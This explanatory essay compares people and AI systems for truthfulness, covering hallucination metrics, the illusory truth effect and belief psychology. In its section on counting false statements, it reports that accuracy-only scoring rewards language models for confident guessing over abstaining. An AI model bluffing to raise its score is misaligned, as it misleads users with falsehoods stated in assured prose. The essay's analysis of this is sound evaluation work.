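# Human baselines for evaluating the truthfulness of AI systems

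## What it means to compare people and AI systems for truthfulness

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. The industry calls this hallucination, and OpenAI uses the word for confident answers that turn out to be untrue (*Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). People give false answers too, so researchers, companies and journalists compare them with language models. The result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

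In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, was asked about hallucination at the company's first developer conference. He said "It really depends on how you measure it", but he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes these remarks from TechCrunch's report.

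Amodei's qualification matters more than his guess. He did not say which people he meant, and groups of people vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with web access (both figures appear in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models). A model that got half of them right would score above the non-experts but below the experts.

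He did not say which questions, either. Test-makers tend to look for questions that models still get wrong. When Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual recall in October 2026, it removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A human score on the old set could not be meaningfully compared with a model's score on the new one.

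A fair comparison also depends on what each speaker may look up. A person answering from memory can fairly be compared with a model that has no web search, but hardly with one that does. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built Halluhard, a test with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Halluhard also counts a claim as a hallucination when the source that the model cites does not support it, so some of the counted claims may be true.

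### Truthful and honest

A comparison of this kind needs a word for avoiding false statements that leaves motives out. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, supply one. They call an AI system *truthful* if it avoids stating falsehoods, for the most part successfully, and *honest* if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. They add a third property, being *undeluded*, which means having only true beliefs. In their notation, where S is any statement, the strict versions are:

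$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded}: \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

The distinction between honesty and truthfulness also applies to people. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. She is honest, but what she says is not truthful. Conversely, suppose a man selling his car tells a buyer that the brakes are new. He thinks they are old, but his wife had them replaced last week without telling him. He is dishonest, even though his statement is true. A dishonest speaker is unlikely to keep saying true things by accident, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest as well.

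The last two formulas together imply the first, since a speaker who says only what she believes, and believes only what is true, says only what is true. So when an honest speaker says something false, it comes from a false belief. People answering quiz questions for a researcher have little reason to lie, so their truthfulness depends mostly on how they came by their beliefs and how readily they voice them. The psychology of belief is therefore relevant to a discussion of AI benchmarks.

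A practical reason to evaluate AI systems for truthfulness rather than honesty is that evaluators can check truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the facts. To check honesty, they would need to know what the system believes, and Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say what a language model's beliefs would be, if it has any. An honest system may also still make false statements, because if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

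This definition of truthfulness is deliberately narrow. A speaker who misleads people with carefully chosen true statements still counts as truthful. Evans and colleagues reserve "broadly truthful" for a system that also avoids misleading people this way and is open about the limits of its knowledge.

Every speaker sometimes says false things, and some falsehoods are nobody's fault. A narrower category is the *negligent falsehood*, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well AI systems of its time can understand the topic, and how strict the standards are in that field. It does not depend on why the system made the statement. If a chatbot repeats a wrong opening time from a museum's own website, the falsehood is not negligent, because the chatbot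 had good grounds for relying on the website. It would be negligent for a chatbot today to tell someone that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because current AI systems can recognise that this is false. This standard compares a system with other AI systems rather than with people. Evans and colleagues, who want stricter standards for AI than for people, would therefore have grounds to fault a system more truthful than any human being if other AI systems of its time could have caught the error.

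### Counting false statements

Put a question to a speaker and, leaving half-right answers aside, the reply is right, or it is false, or there is no real answer. The last case is *abstention*: the speaker declines to answer or says that he does not know. Abstaining does not count as saying something false. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the speaker answers correctly. The *false-statement rate* is the share of all questions to which he gives a false answer, and it has two factors:

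$$\text{false-statement rate} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{share of those answers that are false}$$

A speaker can make fewer false statements by knowing more or by staying silent more often, so the less accurate of two speakers can be the more truthful one. OpenAI gives an example from two of its own models, which it tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | False | Abstained |
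|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered 99% of the questions, and about 76% of its answers were false, so it gave false answers to 75% of all the questions. The newer model answered 48%, and about 54% of its answers were false, so it gave false answers to 26% of all the questions. The older model scored two percentage points higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many false statements.

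Ranking speakers by accuracy alone, as much of the field does, would favor o4-mini. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing. OpenAI gives the example of asking a model for a stranger's birthday. A model that guesses a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while one that says "I don't know" always scores zero. Over many such questions, the guessing model earns on average one point for every 364 false answers, with no penalty for the false ones.

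The false-statement rate has the opposite weakness, because a speaker who never says anything scores a perfect zero. Evans and colleagues concede this, and they ask developers to also aim for systems that state the truth when asked. A report that gives the false-statement rate therefore also needs to give accuracy or the abstention rate.

Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading because their denominators vary. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and never abstains. His false-statement rate is 10%, but his hallucination rate by this definition is 100%, because he bluffed every time he did not know. This is a reasonable measure of bluffing, but it does not give the chance of hearing something false.

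One can often work out the share of questions a model answers falsely from its other scores. Among current models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this test, 4%, so it gives false answers to at most 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description suggests, Fable answers about 22% of the questions falsely. If so, the most accurate model is far from the most truthful, as in OpenAI's older pair.

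### Speakers, judges and listeners

In these evaluations, people serve as speakers to compare with the AI, as judges who mark the answers, and as listeners who may believe them. The psychology of belief matters for each role in a different way.

A *human baseline* is people's measured performance on the same task as an AI system, which evaluators use to interpret the system's score. The *comparison group* is the people whose performance forms the baseline, together with the time, tools and incentives they had. People say what they believe, so anything that spreads false beliefs in a population makes a baseline drawn from it less truthful, and the AI looks better by comparison.

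The choice of comparison group depends on what one wants to know. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It requires this schooling because many real-world tasks call on knowledge that people usually get from formal education. Such a sample shows how a system compares with educated adults in general, but a patient choosing between a chatbot and a doctor needs a baseline of doctors.

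Burnell and colleagues also want people and AI to work under the same conditions, with identical instructions, the same response format and the same access to tools. They admit that tools still cause problems. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events no longer measures memory. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fair again, but the test then measures how well each side searches.

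They also measure a system by the percentage of the comparison group it outperforms, rather than against the group's average. Amodei's "less than humans" would fit both a system just above the median, which does better than about half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile, which does better than nearly everybody.

It is easy to overlook the incentives of the people in the comparison group. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blogger recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school but never on short-answer questions, even though writing "Thomas Edison" for every question about an invention might have earned an occasional point. The blogger's explanation is that most people avoid wild guesses because being badly wrong is embarrassing. Language models have no such reason to hold back, since training rewards lucky guesses and doesn't penalize unlucky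 ones. This is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the same people would abstain more in front of colleagues than in an anonymous online quiz, and so produce two different baselines.

A human baseline is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and where the human test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why. Nobody could expect such details from Amodei in an offhand reply at a conference, but readers cannot check his remark without them.

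Comparing people and AI systems for truthfulness requires judges to decide which answers are false. A judge who shares a popular misconception, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains, will accept answers that repeat it and reject answers that deny it. Such errors would largely cancel out of the comparison if people and AI systems made the same false statements. But Amodei says that AI systems' falsehoods are more surprising than people's, and a judge may be better at catching one kind than the other. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are evaluating. Those who don't must either penalise claims they cannot check or take them on trust.

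Readers of published results often cannot tell how good the human raters were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of computational-linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 that used human ratings of longer texts, found that important details of the studies were under-reported. The review gave credit for any information about a detail, so the true gaps are probably wider. It also found a rapid shift towards using human ratings to check AI judges. In these checks, an AI judge can look reliable because it shares the human raters' misconceptions.

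The false-statement rate doesn't measure whether people believe the statements, but much of the harm depends on whether they do. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10% of questions falsely and its users believe 90% of those false answers, so they pick up nine false beliefs per hundred questions. An acquaintance answers 20% of questions falsely, but the same people believe only 30% of those false answers and pick up six false beliefs, so the chatbot does more harm even though it is more truthful.

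Professional readers can also miss AI falsehoods. Business Today reports that a false citation from Claude appeared in a legal filing in a lawsuit between Anthropic and music publishers, and that Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes users missing errors in plausible citations and confident answers, and warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes. If that is right, the two factors in the invented example are linked, because people may believe a larger share of a system's remaining falsehoods as its false-statement rate falls.

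## Repetition makes statements seem truer

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Through repetition alone, more people can come to believe a falsehood without any new evidence, which can make a human baseline less truthful.

### The standard experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. They asked college students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", though it is a rodent). The later sessions mixed statements from earlier ones with new statements. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) recounts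 that the students rated repeated statements as truer each time they saw them again, and that ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

Most later experiments follow a simpler plan. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. Participants read a series of claims for eight seconds each, then spent 15 minutes on unrelated tasks. They then rated the truth of a longer list, half of it claims they had already read and half of it new ones. The illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated claims minus the average rating of the new ones.

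This difference would mislead if the repeated claims were more believable to begin with. Researchers therefore divide the claims into two sets and show one set beforehand to half the participants and the other set to the rest, so that every claim is repeated for some participants and new for others. They also prefer obscure claims, because people who know the answer have less need to rely on other cues.

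### How large the effect is

The broadest estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The estimated effect was g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for a tendency of small studies to report large effects.

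Studies measure truth on different scales, so a meta-analysis needs a common unit. Hedges' g uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{mean rating of repeated statements} - \text{mean rating of new statements}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. A g of 0.37 means repetition raises ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

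A percentage is easier to picture. Suppose that the ratings of repeated and new statements both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If one draws a rating at random from each, the chance that the repeated statement comes out ahead is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.26) \approx 0.60$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A repeated statement therefore outscores a new one about 60% of the time, against 50% if repetition did nothing. For single statements even this is probably too high. Many experimenters, Hassan and Barber among them, report how much participants' *average* ratings vary. Averages vary less than single ratings do, so dividing by their standard deviation produces a larger g.

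There are also doubts about the studies behind the estimate. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies, of which 129 reported an overall test of the effect. Researchers reported finding the effect in 124 of those (96%). Even if the effect is real, the studies would need a 96% chance of detecting it, on average, to produce that result, and estimates for psychology as a whole put that chance below 50%. Researchers may have left studies that didn't find the effect unpublished. But the unpublished studies that Henderson and colleagues found had a similar share of positive results, so unpublished failures cannot fully explain the high rate unless Henderson's team missed them too.

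Ye and colleagues found a related sign of bias. Small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than big ones, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Their correction essentially estimates what a study with no sampling error would find, but they warn that it works less well when studies differ from one another as much as these do. They also had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects, and the result ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they do so. Henderson and colleagues planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because so many papers left out the necessary figures. The effect is very probably real and fairly small, but the estimate of 0.37 is not reliable to two decimal places.

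The average also hides large differences between conditions.

| Condition in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| People did an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People only read or listened at first exposure | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
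| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |

The effect of repetition nearly vanishes if people have to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it, perhaps because the question makes them consult what they know. This protection seems to wear off after about two days, which would explain why Hasher's students, who judged truth from the start, still showed the effect two weeks later. People who mark AI answers for truth should likewise be fairly safe from the effect within one session, but less so if they see the same false claim in another model's answers the following week. Someone who simply reads a chatbot's answers lacks this protection, like the participants who only read the statements.

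Cues of falsity reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. These cues include fact-checkers' labels, phrases such as "it is unlikely that", unreliable sources and corrections given afterwards. Simply labelling statements as false had no reliable effect (g = 0.04, from five effect sizes), whereas corrections at the end of the exposure phase made the repetition effect strongly negative (g = −1.12, from seven). With so few effect sizes, the ranking of cues could easily change. Cues of truth appeared to strengthen the repetition effect, but this result did not hold under every method of filling in missing data.

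General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes is more like such a warning than a correction of a particular claim, so there is little reason to expect it to have much effect.

The effect was less than half as large for headlines as for ordinary statements. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often chose headlines without making sure they were ambiguous, and that the look of a social media post may make readers wary. Whatever the reason, the figure for headlines is probably a better estimate of the effect for news than the overall average, which comes mostly from trivia.

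Nearly all these experiments showed a statement once before the test, and Ye and colleagues excluded those that showed it more often. People see or hear advertisements and political slogans many times, so Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" up to 27 times in one online session, while the participants rated how interesting each statement was. A week later, 57 of the participants rated how true old and new statements were on a scale from 1 to 6.

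| Times seen a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

One showing raised the average truth rating by 0.62 points, and the other 26 together added 0.61. The increase fits a logarithmic curve better than a straight line, and Hassan and Barber found no significant differences beyond nine showings. A falsehood therefore gains much of its added credibility the first time people see it, and a correction made after many repetitions comes after most of that gain has occurred.

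Hassan and Barber used only true statements, so that nobody would leave the experiment with a false belief. Their most heavily repeated statements therefore moved people towards the truth. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants read an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview repeated the claim that microcredits reduce poverty up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made participants suspect that somebody was trying to persuade them, and this suspicion lowered their ratings.

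### Why repetition has this effect

The most common explanation is *processing fluency*, the felt ease of taking in a statement. A sentence is easier to read the second time. People have learned that statements that are easy to take in are often true, so they treat ease as a sign of truth, although here it comes only from repetition.

If this is right, other ways of making a statement easy to take in should also make it seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in a readable font or in speech that was easy to understand. But the evidence is less consistent than for repetition, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes mixed results from changes such as the visual contrast of the text. Ye and colleagues cite stronger support from experiments in which the effect reversed after people learned to associate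 fluency with falsehood. This reversal would be hard to explain if repetition produced belief directly, without people inferring truth from ease.

Referential theory instead explains the effect by how a statement's ideas are connected in memory. To judge "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", a person draws on what she associates with capybaras, size and marsupials. If she has encountered the statement before, these ideas are already linked in a more coherent network, and she takes the coherence as a sign of truth.

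The two explanations are compatible, and Hassan and Barber treat the stronger links as one reason why a repeated statement becomes fluent. But they predict different results when somebody repeats most of the words and changes how the ideas relate. Suppose a person reads that the capybara is a rodent and later that it is a marsupial. The familiar word "capybara" should make part of the second sentence easier to read. If familiar words were enough, the earlier sentence would make the marsupial claim seem truer. According to research that Ye and colleagues discuss, repetition makes statements seem truer only when the meaning stays consistent, so familiar words alone do not seem to be enough. In the meta-analysis, statements reworded with the same meaning showed at least as large an effect as verbatim repetitions, though only 16 effect sizes bear on this.

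Ye and colleagues caution that their meta-analysis doesn't test the theories against each other. They also mention the possibility that people believe a statement by default just from reading it, which is a separate and disputed thesis about belief.

### Repetition against knowledge

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. For example, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean may find the claim that it is the Atlantic more believable after reading it twice. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues, reports this effect in an experiment that checked afterwards what each participant knew. Fazio and colleagues call this failure to use knowledge that one has *knowledge neglect*.

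Another of their experiments asked whether people consult their knowledge before or after they go by fluency. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses the data, describes 39 people judging 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were true, half were likely to be familiar facts, and half had appeared earlier in the experiment. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that she goes by fluency, and b the probability that she guesses "true" when she does neither. The chance that she calls a repeated false statement true is then

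$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,b]$$

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,b$$

If she always retrieves the knowledge when she looks for it, K equals 1. The knowledge-first formula then gives zero, so repetition cannot fool her. The fluency-first formula still gives F, because she sometimes answers "true" without looking. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened the question.

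It is safer to conclude that knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition than that it doesn't protect them at all. Only 8% of the studies in Henderson and colleagues' catalogue tested what participants already knew. Using lists of facts that participants are assumed not to know is a poor substitute for testing them, since people in one experiment answered 36% of the items on such a list correctly.

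Jiang and colleagues studied convictions rather than isolated facts, using participants who accepted climate science and claims that included some favouring climate sceptics. In the larger of two experiments, 110 participants rated new sceptical claims about 3.0 for truth on a scale from 1 to 6, and repeated ones about 3.65, just past the midpoint of 3.5. They rated new claims in line with climate science about 3.9. Reading a sceptical claim once before thus closed most of the gap between it and a new science claim. But ratings of repeated science claims rose too, to about 4.6, so participants still favoured their own side when both kinds of claim had the same exposure. Some sceptical claims, at least in the first experiment, were true, so accepting one was not always a mistake.

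Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes wildly implausible claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues write that it has not reliably done so, whereas Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it did so even for "The earth is a perfect square". Measurement may partly explain the conflict. Suppose people call a claim true when it feels credible enough, and repetition raises that feeling by a third of a standard deviation for every claim. A claim that half of them would accept without repetition rises to 63% acceptance. A claim that only 2% would accept rises to about 4%, a change that a small study could easily miss. The same effect on credibility would therefore create far fewer false beliefs when the claim is implausible.

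### When familiarity is a reasonable guide

The word "illusory" suggests that people make a mistake when they trust familiar statements. Whether they do depends on where the familiarity comes from. By Bayes' rule, having met a statement before should change a person's odds that it is true as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{met})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{met})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{met} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{met} \mid \text{false})}$$

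Familiarity is evidence that a statement is true if a person is more likely to have encountered true statements than false ones. In a hypothetical case, she has encountered 30% of the true statements on a subject and 20% of the false ones. If she thought a statement was equally likely to be true or false before considering its familiarity, recognising it should raise her estimate of the probability that it is true from 50% to 60%.

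In the laboratory, researchers choose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth. The last fraction in the formula is then 1, so recognising a statement from earlier in the experiment should not affect how likely a participant thinks it is to be true. Outside the laboratory, people often have some control over which statements they encounter. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that they may surround themselves with trustworthy people and seek out reliable newspapers, which makes familiarity a useful guide to truth. An advertiser can exploit this reliance on familiarity by repeating a misleading claim until it feels familiar.

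Repetition from a single source is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Ten people who read the same false report, or got the same wrong answer from one AI system, provide little more evidence than one of them does. A listener who judges a claim by how familiar it is may not notice whether its sources are independent.

### Whether language models show the effect

Researchers can ask language models for truth ratings before and after repetition, though no one can measure a feeling of ease in them. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 1,000 people and to 1,000 simulated participants, created by prompting a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Participants rated statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), then rated a second list in which half the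 statements came from the first.

GPT-3 kept no memory from one prompt to the next. Griffin and colleagues therefore began the second prompt with a recap of the first statements and the ratings that the model had given them. For each statement they compared the average rating without earlier exposure, r, with the average after exposure, r′:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

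On the 1-to-6 scale, the offset is the rise for a statement that started in the middle, and the tilt shows whether statements that started higher gained more or less. When the first rating was about something other than truth, the offset for truth was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and both tilts were negative. Among people, a statement that started at 2 gained about half a point, while one that started at 5 gained almost nothing. When the first rating was also about truth, neither people nor GPT-3 showed any effect, which is consistent with the later meta-analysis. Because the study included 1,000 people, it is also evidence that the human effect does not come only from small studies.

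The ratings of interest, importance and sentiment served as a control. People often come to like things more because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. If repetition raised every rating, a rise in truth ratings would not be evidence of an effect specific to truth. Griffin and colleagues found a significant rise only for truth, in both people and GPT-3.

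Three years later, the result looks much less general. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models with the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared only once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings across the four models and four kinds of rating. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

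| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues report that repetition affected four models differently. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, which they count as an illusory truth effect. All of Qwen's ratings rose, with importance rising most, so they attribute the change to mere exposure. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but less important, less interesting and less cheerful. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, but it rated repeated statements less interesting.

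The result for Gemma is less certain than it looks in the table. When Bouleimen and colleagues fitted an equation like Griffin's, the offsets for truth and importance were almost the same (0.87 and 0.88 at the higher of two randomness settings). This means that for a statement in the middle of the scale, repetition raised Gemma's importance rating about as much as its truth rating. The difference in the table comes from averaging over all statements, including those Gemma already rated high or low.

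Whether the rise is specific to truth may also matter little to a user. Qwen rated repeated statements a full point truer, a slightly larger increase than Gemma's. The control ratings help explain this increase, but it can still do harm.

The ratings provide less evidence than their number implies, because the models gave practically identical ratings when Bouleimen and colleagues ran the same test again. The posts around a statement accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself did. The effect may therefore depend on the setting as well as the model. Bouleimen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Their experiment shows that one cannot assume the effect in language models, but it does not show how common the effect is among them.

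All of this concerns repetition within a prompt. Processing a prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the repetition does not affect the next user unless the system saves the conversation and includes it in a later prompt. A benchmark that asks each question in a new conversation would not detect the effect of repetition.

Repetition in training data can have a more lasting effect, because the model adjusts its weights to predict that text, and a claim that occurs often can then affect its answers to everyone. Griffin and colleagues considered training GPT-3 further on their statements, but decided that this would be more like asking people about facts they had learnt at school. GPT-5-nano's steady truth ratings therefore don't show that it is immune to popular errors. Showing a model the same post five times can leave its rating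 unchanged, but the model can still give an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely in the human text it learned from.

### From truth ratings to false beliefs

The illusory truth effect is the difference between how true people rate repeated statements and how true they rate new ones. It doesn't measure how much people get wrong. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had 160 people rate 60 health statements, half of them true, from 1 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant had seen half of the statements once before.

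| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| True statements | 73.8 | 77.0 |

Repetition raised the ratings of false statements by about four points. Participants still rated true statements about 34 points higher than false ones, a gap more than seven times as large as the effect of repetition. Even after repetition, the average rating of false statements stayed on the false side of the scale.

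Repetition also made true statements seem truer. It could therefore make people's beliefs more accurate if they mostly encounter true statements, and less accurate if they mostly encounter false ones. Which happens more often depends on what people read and hear, and this can differ between comparison groups even when they have the same schooling.

A slightly higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has formed a new belief. A participant who moves from 40 to 44 still leans towards "false", and might say "I don't know" if the experimenter allowed it. But even a small increase can affect sharing. In the same experiment, people were a little more willing to share repeated false statements than new ones (27.8 against 25.8 on a 100-point scale), and the rise in perceived accuracy accounted for the overall effect of repetition on sharing.

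Researchers have to ask people directly to find out how common a false belief is. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only a tenth of their brains. Repetition may help explain why the myth is so widespread among teachers, but researchers could not have calculated those percentages from an effect size of 0.37.

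## Whether people accept claims by default

Repetition makes a statement somewhat easier to believe. Some psychologists and philosophers make the much stronger claim that people believe every statement as soon as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. They call this thesis *default acceptance*, or the Spinozan theory. If it is true, anyone who reads and understands a false answer believes it at least briefly, even the first time they read it.

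Default acceptance is different from the trust thesis, which holds that people presume speakers are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Suppose a stranger tells Anna that the next station is closed. If default acceptance is true, she believes this as soon as she understands the sentence, whatever she thinks of the stranger. If the trust thesis is true, she believes it because she takes him to be honest, and she might not have believed it if she had seen him wink at a friend.

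Either thesis could be true without the other. Default acceptance also applies to idle thoughts and lines in a novel, where there is no speaker to trust. Conversely, Anna might consider the stranger's statement without believing it, then accept it because people rarely lie about stations.

The term *truth bias* adds to the confusion because researchers use it in work on both theses. It means only that people judge more statements to be true or honest than really are, and each thesis explains this pattern differently.

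### The argument from distraction

In his 1991 article *How Mental Systems Believe*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert presented the dispute over default acceptance as one between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that the mind first holds an idea without taking a position on it, then judges it true or false. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that a person can "unaccept" it only afterward, if she finds it false.

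*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the Cartesian and Spinozan accounts to two libraries in which nearly all the books are nonfiction. The Cartesian librarian reads each new book, then gives it a blue tag if it is nonfiction and a red tag if it is fiction. The Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work, but a novel he has not yet read has no tag, so it looks just like nonfiction.

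Once both librarians have finished, they give the same answers about every book. They differ only if somebody interrupts them. Asked about a new novel, the Cartesian librarian says he doesn't know yet, while the Spinozan librarian says it is nonfiction. Gilbert's argument applies this test to people:

1. Understanding a statement comes first. Any further checking comes later and takes effort.
2. A distracting task, which psychologists call *cognitive load*, cuts off the later steps. What people then believe shows what their minds had done by that point.
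3. If accepting and rejecting are two outcomes of a single check, as Descartes thought, distraction should impair both equally. If acceptance comes with understanding and rejection takes an extra step, distraction should impair only rejection.
4. In experiments, distraction impairs only rejection.
5. Therefore people accept a statement in the act of understanding it.

The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from two experiments.

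In the first experiment, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language. The words were made up, so nobody could rely on earlier knowledge. A sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually followed. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students saw the sentences again as questions and chose between "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen".

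| Statement and answer | Without a tone | With a tone |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, answered "true" | 55% | 58% |
| True statement, answered "false" | 22% | 17% |
| False statement, answered "false" | 55% | 35% |
| False statement, answered "true" | 21% | 33% |

The tone made students much worse at recalling that a statement was false, but no worse at recalling that one was true. To check whether unsure students were just guessing "true", Gilbert and colleagues mixed in sentences that nobody had seen before. When students wrongly claimed to remember one of these, they more often called it false (8%) than true (3%), so a habit of guessing "true" doesn't seem to explain the result.

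This evidence is limited, however. Each student saw only two false statements with a tone, for 70 answers in all. The rise in "true" answers from 21% to 33% is about eight answers, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). Students also did not always mistake a false statement for a true one when they failed to recall that it was false. Correct answers fell by 20 percentage points, but "true" answers rose by only 12, and "no information" and "never seen" answers made up the difference. Even with the tone, students called false statements false about as often as they called them true.

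Two further experiments by the same team gave similar results. In one, students learned whether people's smiles were sincere. In the other, students who had speed-read false sentences about an imaginary animal called a glark later judged more of them to be true.

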